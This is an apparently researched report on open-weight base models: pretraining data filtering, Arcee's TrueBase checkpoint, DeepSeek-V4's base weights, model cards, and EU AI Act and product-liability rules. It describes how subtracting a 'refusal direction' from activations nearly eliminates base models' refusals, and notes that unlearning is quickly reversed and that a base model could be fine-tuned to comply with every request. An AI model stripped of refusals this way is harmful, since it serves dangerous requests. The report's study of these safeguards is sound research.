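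*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and reports that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing post-training safeguards. Its own experiments concern models trained on protein sequences, which biologists use to study and design proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks on viral proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because one might have expected them to work out more of what was missing. But the largest had only 3 billion parameters, and language models can learn a fact from many more indirect sources than protein models can.

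In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text while it learned everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained only with filtering. They also confirmed that attackers can quickly reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining.

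gpt-oss is the main counterexample. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and had roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had not had its biology data reduced in this way, after training both not to refuse. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the filter had no clear effect. They saw one possible benefit, that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

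A likely reason is that OpenAI's filter was mild. Halving the data does little to remove a fact that appears in hundreds of documents, whereas the experiments that worked tried to remove the whole subject. Casper and colleagues similarly concluded from several studies that filtering seems to work for entire scientific fields, but less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They also say that companies rarely disclose how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter worked and another failed. A developer's statement in a model card that it filtered the data is therefore a weak assurance without a test like the one OpenAI ran.

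Some dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. Defending a computer network takes much the same knowledge as attacking it, so filtering out hacking knowledge would also make a model a worse security assistant. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) admits that such knowledge is hard to filter well, but still considers filtering the safer option while post-training safeguards are so weak. Filtering also does not help when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a filtered model can still use a dangerous document that a search tool retrieves, and recommends combining filtering with other defences.

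*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and the full version to trusted users. A developer of open weights cannot separate users this way once the files are public. A vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered base model would have to train the missing biology back in, which would take more compute the better the filter works.

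## Trinity-Large-TrueBase in 2026 and the search for an untouched base model

Developers who filter or rewrite their pretraining text shape a model before post-training begins, so a base model can differ a great deal from one trained on plain web text. In January 2026 Arcee AI, an American start-up of about 30 people, published a checkpoint called TrueBase, which it presented as an exception.

### Three checkpoints from one run

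Arcee used to fine-tune other companies' models for business customers. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, told VentureBeat that it began training its own because Western developers had stopped publishing strong models and many large organisations could not use Chinese ones. The biggest, Trinity Large, is a mixture-of-experts model like Grok-1. It has about 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 processors. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* puts the cost of the whole effort, including salaries and data, at $20 million.

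Arcee published the model at three points in its training.

| Checkpoint | Pretraining tokens | Learning rate | Training after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | 10 trillion | still at its peak | none |
| Base | 17 trillion | lowered in stages | extension to long documents |
| Preview | 17 trillion | lowered in stages | the same, then light post-training |

Preview was the version for ordinary users. Its post-training was brief because Arcee had spent most of its computer time on pretraining. In *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, Atkins (2026) announced a fourth checkpoint in April, a reasoning model with two more months of post-training.

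### Annealing and instruction data

Arcee gives two reasons for calling the 10-trillion-token checkpoint a true base model. The first is that it had not yet begun learning-rate annealing, in which developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Each update to the weights uses a small sample of text, so it points only roughly in the right direction, and at a high rate the weights keep overshooting. Take a model with one weight $w$, a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each measured slope. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the loss settles at an average of about

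$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

above its minimum. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of that excess. Real networks are far more complicated, but developers anneal them for the same reason.

According to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues' *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee held the learning rate constant for most of the run, lowered it along a smooth curve to a tenth of its peak, and then lowered it to a twentieth while training the model on long documents. Developers often save their best data for the annealing phase, when the rate falls. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, the model card for an earlier, smaller checkpoint of the same kind, describes an annealing mix with high proportions of maths and code. An annealed model has therefore usually been trained on a different mix of data as well as at a lower learning rate.

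The second reason is instruction data, the sample requests and answers that developers normally save for post-training but can also add to the pretraining text. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, said in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that true base models stopped existing around Qwen2 and definitely by Qwen2.5, two generations of Alibaba's open models. He thinks developers now use roughly the last 30% of pretraining to make the model easier to post-train.

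In *The Base Model is Dead*, Varun Singh (2026), who led Trinity's pretraining, argues that a base model's main purpose is now to prepare for reinforcement learning. Singh points to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pretraining mix includes three categories of fine-tuning data. Singh also has a technical reason for introducing such data early. A mixture-of-experts model learns which experts should handle which text, and if post-training brings in very different text, the model may send most of it to a few experts and overload them.

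Arcee's claim that "most" base releases contain instruction data is plausible, but Arcee gives no count, and few developers publish the data needed to make one. The practice is also older than Atkins suggests, since Galactica, released in 2022, was pretrained on instruction data. Developers now do this on a larger scale, and they do it to help with later training.

Arcee also followed the trend. Atkins said that its smaller models had taught it to put more effort into the late stages of pretraining, and Singh favours synthetic data. TrueBase is a snapshot taken before most of this happened in a modern training run, so publishing it took Arcee very little extra work.

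### The model card

Arcee AI says it released *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* because "most base model releases include instruction data, annealed training dynamics, or early alignment stages". It recommends the checkpoint for research, including work on the model's internals, and for fine-tuning from a clean start. It also lists four limitations. The model is "not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone", takes substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, may behave in raw or unstable ways, and was not trained on contexts longer than about 8,000 tokens.

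Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, the card for the later checkpoint, repeats all four warnings, but the last one is wrong for this model, whose context Arcee extended to 512,000 tokens according to the same card. Someone evidently copied the list from one card to the other. The mistake is small, but it suggests that Arcee did not base the warnings on how each model behaved.

The Base card contains a more important error. Arcee lists "Instruction data: None" for Base as well as TrueBase, but Sirovatka and colleagues report that the long-document training included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, along with instruction-style maths and code. That stage used about 117 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, so the effect may be modest. Still, a researcher who trusted the card could wrongly choose Base for a study of models without instruction training.

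Neither card includes the most common warning since GPT-2, that the model may state falsehoods. Arcee had reason to include it, because even Preview answered only 24% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly. The omission probably matters little to researchers who can run a 400-billion-parameter model, since they already know that models make such errors. A figure like 24% would have been more useful to them than the usual warning.

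### What the last 7 trillion tokens added

Arcee tested both base checkpoints on the same benchmarks, mostly with worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | TrueBase | Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 48.2% | 65.2% | +17.0 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 51.6% | 66.0% | +14.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 80.4% | 91.4% | +10.9 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 57.8% | 65.7% | +7.9 |
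| Short Python programs (MBPP+) | 81.0% | 88.6% | +7.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 78.5% | 82.6% | +4.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 40.9% | 43.9% | +3.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 81.0% | 83.3% | +2.3 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 81.5% | 80.8% | −0.6 |

TrueBase already contained most of the factual knowledge. The later training stages mainly improved maths, reasoning and programming, which is consistent with Arcee increasing the share of maths and code in the later data. The science result is weaker evidence, because each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

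These scores don't isolate the effect of annealing. Between the two checkpoints, Arcee added 7 trillion tokens, changed the mixture, lowered the learning rate and trained on long documents. Separating these effects would take another run, such as one that annealed from the 10-trillion-token mark on the same data as before. Outsiders could attempt this with TrueBase, but they would need Arcee's data and a very large cluster.

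The gap also matters to anyone who tests an early checkpoint for worrying abilities. The rawest checkpoint shows early pretraining most clearly, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. TrueBase made more than twice as many mistakes as Base on school maths, although both are base models from the same run. Arcee also says annealed models usually respond better to fine-tuning, and recommends Base to people who want to build something.

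### How much of the data was machine-written

In its announcement, Arcee presented TrueBase as the way to find out what the model had learned "from the data alone", but much of that data came from other language models. DatologyAI, which prepared Trinity's training text, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and combined them with 12 trillion tokens of curated web text. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from this mix.

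Most of the synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion tokens, is rewritten web pages, and the rest includes code and other languages. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, DatologyAI chose good pages and had models rephrase them, sometimes in a more instructive tone and sometimes as questions and answers. Singh said in a talk that the purpose was to expose the model to the same information repeatedly in different words. For example, the sentence "Python dictionary keys must be hashable" might become "A Python dictionary requires hashable keys."

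How much of this data TrueBase was trained on depends on the order of the training phases. The mix had three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues write that the 17 trillion tokens used for training kept these proportions, which would put the end of the first phase at about 11 trillion. In its announcement, Arcee gave phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion. By either account, TrueBase comes from the first phase.

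Neither company has published the synthetic share of each phase, but the totals set limits. The second and third phases contain 7 trillion tokens together, so even if they were entirely synthetic, at least 1 trillion of the 8 trillion synthetic tokens must be in the first. At most, all 8 trillion are. If TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens are a fair sample of that phase, the amount of synthetic text it saw lies between

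$$\frac{1}{13}\times 10 \approx 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{8}{13}\times 10 \approx 6.2$$

trillion tokens, or 8% to 62% of its training. An even spread would give 40%. The true figure is probably well above the minimum, because most of the synthetic text was rewritten web pages and general web text was most common in the first phase.

Arcee defended this, VentureBeat reported, as different from the usual synthetic data, in which a small model learns to talk like a larger one. The aim was to condense web pages so that the model would learn to reason about the information instead of memorising exact wording. The purpose does differ, but the words still came from the rewriting model, which may have passed on its habits of phrasing and its omissions. If the first phase included pages rewritten as questions and answers, TrueBase also practised answering questions, even though Arcee added no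 instruction data.

According to Singh, Microsoft excluded synthetic text from MAI-Thinking-1's training data and filtered out web pages written by language models. That makes the model closer to a model of human writing, but its data still isn't raw, since only 15% of it is web text, compared with about 85% for GPT-3.

TrueBase is therefore more useful for seeing what this mixture produces before post-training than for learning what a model picks up from human writing. VentureBeat suggested that regulated companies could use it for "authentic audits" without inheriting hidden biases. This seems too strong, because an auditor cannot tell whether a given bias came from the web or from the rewriting. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) reports that the corpus comes entirely from public sources, and names several of them, but Arcee published the weights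 without the finished corpus.

### Base models that refuse

Even a base model trained without any machine-written text may behave in ways that people associate with safety training, such as refusing harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from an existing benchmark to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the original LLaMA 7B) and to a chat version of each. They formatted each request as a turn in a conversation with an assistant and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

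On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not failing to answer at random. On this test, post-training added 42 percentage points to the refusal rate, though someone who assumed that base models never refuse would credit it with all 90.

The researchers also looked inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations over 32 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 32 harmless ones, which gave a "refusal direction" $r$. They could then remove that direction from any activation $a$:

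$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r ,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In the Qwen and Gemma base models this almost eliminated refusals, even when they calculated the direction from the chat version. Adding the direction instead raised refusals to over 88%. They concluded that post-training had mostly strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

Developers trained both models after ChatGPT's release, so its refusals may have spread across the web and into their training text. This cannot be the only source of refusals, because LLaMA also refused about half the requests, and Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. Unlike the later models' refusals, LLaMA's were short and blunt. Adding its own refusal direction often made it claim that it did not understand or was not able to help, and removing the direction didn't stop it from refusing. Leaked ChatGPT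 text may therefore explain the polished style of later base models, though Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA was also a weaker model, which could account for some of the difference.

Commenters on the post suggested other possible causes. Lawrence Chan pointed out that Alibaba had put synthetic text and "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into Qwen2's pretraining, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. Another commenter noted that assistants in ordinary writing often decline harmful instructions, and that a model asked to continue the words of a "henchman" would probably refuse less often. This seems likely to explain part of the effect, because the test always asked the model to continue an assistant's words.

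The exact percentages deserve little weight because the study covered only three models, identified refusals by their opening phrases and counted confused replies as refusals. Small changes to a prompt can change a base model's output a great deal. In one test reported in the discussion, EleutherAI's 12-billion-parameter Pythia model refused 13% of the requests with a plain prompt. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand.

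The word "unaligned" in a notice like Arcee's accurately describes the training, because Arcee had not trained TrueBase to be safe. Given these results, though, it could mislead people about how the model behaves. A researcher might assume that TrueBase never refuses and so misjudge how much safety training contributes to the tuned versions. A company might try a few harmful requests, see refusals and conclude that the model has some protection, although a different prompt could remove it.

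Arcee published only capability scores, but it could have avoided both mistakes by running a similar test and publishing the refusal rate with the prompt it used. TrueBase would be an interesting model to test because its training text included synthetic text and public collections of web pages gathered after ChatGPT's release, but no deliberately added instruction data.

### Releases that include the data

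Published research on TrueBase is harder to find than praise for it. Its size may be one reason. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take about 800 GB, and Arcee's speed tests used a compressed version on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. But the smaller pre-anneal checkpoint, which has 26 billion parameters and is much easier to run, had only 61 downloads on Hugging Face in one recent month. By contrast, users on one hosting service put 3.37 trillion tokens through Preview in its first two months.

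Researchers who need a base model for comparison have used smaller models available at more stages of training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent more references. Closed models have no untuned version available, so a researcher cannot separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models. The study therefore uses two Llama 3.1 models and one from OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's earlier family, each at four stages from base to final version. Trinity has fewer stages to compare, and Arcee released no version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so a researcher could measure what Preview's post-training changed but not which part of it was responsible.

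A study like this also depends on a base model that has not seen instruction data. Otherwise the base will behave partly like a tuned model, and the comparison will underestimate what instruction training does. Arcee's reason for publishing TrueBase is sound on this point, although its checkpoint only partly solves the problem.

OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's next model family, would not count as a true base model by Arcee's standard because its late pretraining included machine-written reasoning examples. But it is easier to investigate because the institute published its data, which made the "chicken" experiment possible. Only Arcee and DatologyAI could run a similar experiment on TrueBase. Arcee also used scanned text published by the Allen Institute for its own long-document training.

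Open releases can still omit information. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where reasoning models' use of the word "wait" comes from, uses a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning directly on the base. The last checkpoint came without its training step number, so the study could not place it on the same scale as the others.

On 3 September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. Reuters reported that the release includes weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, so that researchers can retrace how the models developed. The models range from one small enough for a smartwatch to one with 375 billion parameters, nearly the size of TrueBase. Until then, researchers who wanted both published data and intermediate checkpoints mostly had to use much smaller models.

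IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said he wanted to establish a reference point for a truly open release and to show regulators that openness and competitive performance are compatible. The account of what IFM published comes from Xing. Outsiders will need time to confirm that they can reproduce the results, and few could afford to try with a 375-billion-parameter model. Checking the data costs much less. A researcher can search K2 Horizon's pretraining text for any instructions or machine-written pages and count them, but can only place the synthetic share of TrueBase's training between 8% and 62%.

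## DeepSeek-V4's base weights in 2026 and the rules that apply to them

On 24 April 2026, three months after Arcee released TrueBase, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V4, which included a base model four times the size of TrueBase. V4 came in two sizes, each with a base version and a tuned one, and anyone could download all four. DeepSeek published no warning about what the models might write. The only notice was the warranty disclaimer in the MIT licence, a short permissive software licence. The release therefore shows how far a legal disclaimer alone protects a developer.

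### Four sets of weights

Both sizes are mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek (2026) announced the release as a preview. By August it had published an official version of the tuned V4-Pro to replace the preview, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*.

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes pretraining Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion. To make the tuned versions, DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. It then merged them into a single model by logit distillation, with more than ten specialists as teachers.

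Neither base model would count as a true base by Arcee's standard. DeepSeek lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak near the end of pretraining and added "agentic data" (presumably records of multi-step tasks with tools) in a late phase to improve coding. It disclosed this in the technical report but not in the model card, so someone who read only the card could assume the base was trained only on ordinary text. DeepSeek also removed mass-produced machine-written pages from its web data but did not report how much synthetic text remained.

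Few people have the hardware to run Pro's base, the larger of the two. DeepSeek stores most of its parameters in one byte each, so the weights take up about 1.6 TB and would alone fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H100 processors. Flash's base needs about 284 GB, or four such processors. In the first weeks after the release, DeepSeek's collection page on Hugging Face showed 11,400 downloads of Pro's base and 2.97 million of the tuned version. For Flash, the figures were 11,900 and 1.72 million. Download counts include automated ones, but a gap this large suggests that the base models mainly interest specialists.

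Those specialists can compare each base with its tuned version, which they cannot do with Muse Spark Open or gpt-oss. But DeepSeek stores most of the tuned model's parameters in four bits instead of eight, and it simulated the coarser rounding during post-training so that the model would adapt to it. A researcher who finds a difference between the two sets of weights will have to work out whether it came from the new training or the new number format.

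### What the base scores leave out

DeepSeek's model card lists 24 benchmark scores for each base model. Only two of those tests, the MMLU-Pro exam and the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, also appear in the tuned models' results. The tuned models have three modes. One answers directly, and the other two write out their reasoning first, one at greater length than the other.

| Test | Model | Base, with worked examples | Tuned, no reasoning | Tuned, high effort | Tuned, maximum effort |
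|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Pro | 73.5% | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Flash | 68.3% | 83.0% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Pro | 55.2% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Flash | 30.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% |

Post-training raised the exam scores, but both tuned models did worse than their bases on the factual questions unless they reasoned at maximum effort. The drop probably overstates how much knowledge they lost. The base models saw 25 worked examples first, which taught them to give a short answer every time, and DeepSeek lists no worked examples for the tuned versions. A tuned model may also decline to answer when it is unsure, which scores nothing on this test. If Pro's base answered every question, it got about 45% of them wrong, a figure DeepSeek could have put in a warning.

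The scores also show which differences between the two sizes came from pretraining. Pro's base model beat Flash's by 25 points on SimpleQA Verified, and the gap was still 24 points after post-training, at maximum effort. On a set of mixed reasoning puzzles, the two base models were less than a point apart, and the tuned versions were similarly close on a test of olympiad-level maths, scoring 89.8% and 88.4%. DeepSeek attributes the gap on SimpleQA Verified to larger models retaining more knowledge from pretraining. This fits the earlier evidence that a base model is a good guide to the facts its tuned version will know.

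The base model's performance is a much worse guide to the tuned model's reasoning. On problems from a February 2026 maths competition, the tuned V4-Pro scored 31.7% when it answered directly and 95.2% at maximum effort, with the same weights. DeepSeek did not test the base model on these problems, and the base model's 64.5% on an older set of maths problems would not have helped predict either score.

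There are no base-model scores for agent tasks either. The tuned V4-Pro completed 67.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. GPT-4's base model was nearly useless as an agent, but V4's might do better because its pretraining included agentic data. Outsiders with enough hardware can test this. The base-model scores for code come from a single attempt at each problem, so they miss abilities that appear only after many attempts.

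The table doesn't cover behaviour, and DeepSeek did not report how often the base models wrote toxic text, complied with dangerous requests or refused harmless ones. In 2022, Meta published unflattering measurements of OPT-175B's toxicity and bias. DeepSeek ran all the base tests in its internal framework. It also kept the training data private, so outsiders can't check whether that data included the test questions.

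### A release with no safety notice

Neither the V4-Pro model card nor the V4-Flash card, which FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* reproduces, includes a safety statement. DeepSeek's technical report discusses limitations, but they concern the complexity of the design and the team's incomplete understanding of why training sometimes became unstable. The discussion doesn't cover false or harmful output.

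The base models may not have had model cards of their own. Hugging Face displays a README.md file as the model card, and users proposed adding one to each base model's page. kartik1911, in *Create README.md*, proposed a 200-line file for the larger model, and Martafnoguera, in *Create README.md*, proposed an empty one for Flash's base. DeepSeek had not accepted either request when the pages were copied, weeks after the release. Users would be unlikely to propose creating a file that already existed, so anyone who went straight to the base weights probably found no explanation.

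In a separate technical document, DeepSeek (2026) names Pro and Flash but not the base versions, and describes the intended uses as everyday ones, such as answering questions and general agent tasks. That advice does not suit a base model. Customers who use V4 through DeepSeek's servers must accept its terms of service, while people who download the weights get only the MIT licence.

The licence is about 170 words long. It lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. It provides the material "as is", without any warranty, and states that the authors will not be liable for any claim or damages. Of the three things a notice can do, this wording is meant only to shift responsibility. It doesn't inform readers about V4, since the same sentences accompany millions of unrelated programs, and it doesn't discourage any use.

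Leaving out warnings and a ban on misuse is partly defensible. Specialists with 20 processors available know that a base model invents facts, and a ban would have been hard to enforce. But DeepSeek could have told them what they did not know, such as the refusal rate, the share of agentic data or the error rate on SimpleQA Verified. The omission also left room for others to add notices. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the tuned V4-Pro on its own service, tells users that they are responsible for complying with all applicable laws.

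### What a warranty disclaimer covers

A warranty is a promise about quality, and a licence is an arrangement between the developer and the person who accepts it. By refusing a warranty, DeepSeek makes it harder for a company that downloads V4 to sue over poor performance. If a start-up built a shopping assistant on the base weights and lost money because the assistant quoted wrong prices, it would have a weak case, since it took the model for free and without a warranty.

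The disclaimer has limits even between these two parties. German law, for example, does not let people exclude liability in advance for harm they cause on purpose. Under EU consumer law, a term that excludes a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury may be unfair, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer.

The licence has still less force against people the assistant harms and against regulators. The people harmed have usually never seen the licence, let alone accepted it, as was also true of the people in the defamation cases over chatbots. Regulators enforce duties that come from legislation, and a developer cannot use a licence to release itself from those duties. The EU has passed laws that matter for both groups.

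### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers a developer outside Europe if it places a model on the EU market. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, offering a model for public download is one way of doing so.

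An ordinary developer's main duties are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

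| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | exempt | required |
| Information for companies building on the model | exempt | required |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | exempt | required |
| Copyright policy | required | required |
| Public summary of training data | required | required |
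| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and security | not required | required |

The exemption assumes that open weights already give outsiders much of what the documentation would contain, which is only partly true because nobody can work out the training process from the weights. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

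The Commission lists in its guidelines the licence terms that disqualify a model from the exemption. They include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, setting thresholds based on the number of users, and requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A developer may still require credit or require people to share modified versions on similar terms. It may also restrict uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

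LLaMA's non-commercial licence and Llama 2's threshold of 700 million users would have failed this test. Muse Spark Open's revenue threshold for hosting companies looks likely to fail too. BLOOM's 13 forbidden uses are harder to classify because some are so broad. The guidelines do not bind courts, so these outcomes are only probable.

V4's MIT licence easily meets the Commission's licence requirements. DeepSeek charges for access to its own servers, but the Commission does not count an optional paid service as a charge for the model if people can also download the model for free. The usage information is weaker because the Commission expects it to cover a model's limitations as well as its capabilities, and the V4 model cards hardly mention limitations.

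DeepSeek does not mention the AI Act in its technical document, but the headings closely follow the documentation form that the EU offers developers. The document's description of the training data would probably not satisfy the Act's duty to publish a summary of that data. It names two categories of pretraining data, public data from the internet and data licensed from other companies. The Commission's template requires far more, including a list of the web domains that supplied the most text. DeepSeek may have published a fuller summary elsewhere. The MIT licence does not exempt it from the duty.

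A company that fine-tunes the base model itself may have few of these duties. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For V4-Pro that would be over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most companies could afford. A start-up could therefore fine-tune the base model to comply with every request and publish the result without documenting it as a model developer. It would still have any duties the Act attaches to the product it builds.

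### Is V4-Pro above the compute threshold?

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. DeepSeek gives no total in its technical document, but outsiders can estimate one. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, making six operations in all. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is

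$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (4.9\times 10^{10}) \times (3.3\times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7\times 10^{24}.$$

V4-Pro's pretraining compute comes out 3% below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model card gives only "more than 32T" tokens, and using 32 trillion lowers the result to 9.4 × 10²⁴. Flash comes out at about 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the threshold.

A rough formula cannot settle a 3% difference. It leaves out some of the arithmetic the model uses to relate tokens to one another. It also counts about 0.9 billion parameters that the model only looks up, which inflates the total by nearly 2%. DeepSeek also had to repeat some steps when training became unstable. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. DeepSeek's use of low-precision numbers does not reduce the count, because the Act defines an operation without regard to precision.

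Besides pretraining, the Act counts all other computation meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. V4-Pro would cross the threshold if everything after pretraining came to more than 3 × 10²³ operations. If post-training had taken the same share as InstructGPT's in 2022, under 2% of pretraining, the total would have been about 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

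Post-training probably took more computation than the remaining margin. In reinforcement learning, a model first writes an answer, using about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then trains on it, using about six. At eight operations, V4-Pro would have used up the margin after 760 billion tokens. Spread over ten specialists and the final model, that is about 70 billion tokens each, or 7 million answers of 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek's earlier work also suggests that V4 exceeded the margin. The company reported using about 147,000 processor-hours to turn the base model of DeepSeek-V3 into its reasoning model R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to train V3. Hours are an imperfect measure because processors do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text, but V4's post-training was more elaborate than R1's.

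V4-Pro's training computation is therefore more likely than not above 10²⁵ operations, though outsiders can't prove it. For instance, it is unclear whether DeepSeek would have to count the full training of every specialist or only the computation used to combine them. A developer that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite the computation. DeepSeek could cite its technical report's estimate that V4-Pro trails the frontier by three to six months. But it also advertised performance "rivaling the world's top closed-source models", which would make that argument harder to sustain.

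If V4-Pro poses systemic risk, DeepSeek loses the open-source exemption. It would have to test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The lack of safety information on the model card, already unhelpful, would become a legal problem. The Commission treats a model and any versions its developer later trains from it as one model, so DeepSeek should also have to consider the base weights, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

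A developer that published only a raw checkpoint, as xAI did with Grok-1, and did no further training would have less computation to count toward the threshold than one that also trained its model to behave safely. Near the threshold, the raw checkpoint could therefore fall under lighter rules, even though others could finish training it. The Commission can limit this problem by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

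### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act lets regulators punish a developer but does not compensate people who are hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data that a defective product causes, even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software and AI systems, and it covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

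A manufacturer cannot limit or exclude this liability by contract. If it could, the protection would quickly disappear, because every seller would exclude liability in its terms and buyers would have no practical choice but to accept. Allowing exclusions would also make little sense for bystanders, who have not signed anything. Under the directive, a patient harmed by a medication assistant built on V4 could sue the assistant's maker regardless of its terms of use, and the warranty disclaimer in DeepSeek's licence would be irrelevant to the claim.

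Warnings also have limited value. A court must consider a product's labels and instructions when deciding whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. But according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning that "this model may produce false information" would probably do little to protect the maker of the medication assistant if the assistant regularly recommended dangerous doses. This approach is stricter than the Georgia judge's in the ChatGPT defamation case, where the warnings counted in OpenAI's favour, although the directive does not cover defamation.

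The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawmakers did not want to discourage volunteers from sharing code, so merely putting such software in a public repository does not make its author liable. A company that builds the software into a commercial product becomes liable for the software's defects. EleutherAI, which gave its models away as a research group, seems to fit the exemption well.

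DeepSeek's position is less clear. It gave the weights away, but it sells access to the same models and the free downloads advertise that service, so a court could see the release as part of its business. DeepSeek could also argue that a file of weights is not a product, because the directive excludes pure information and "mere source code". But weights that a computer can run look more like software than a document. A court would also have to decide what makes a base model defective. DeepSeek could argue that nobody is entitled to expect safe medical advice from a model that only continues text, but that argument would be much stronger if the model card had said the base model was unsuitable for such uses.

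The release date also protects DeepSeek. V4 went on the market in April 2026, before the directive takes effect, so the older rules from 1985 should govern the original release. Lawyers could still dispute whether that date also applies to a copy someone downloads in 2027. A business that launches a new product built on V4 after 9 December gets much less protection from the date. It will face the new rules with a component whose developer has disclaimed all responsibility, so the missing safety tests should matter more to its lawyers than they did to DeepSeek's.

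### American policy on open weights

The United States has no comparable federal duties for developers of open models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024. The NTIA recommended against restricting open weights then, because there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. It did not rule out future restrictions, and proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if those signs appeared.

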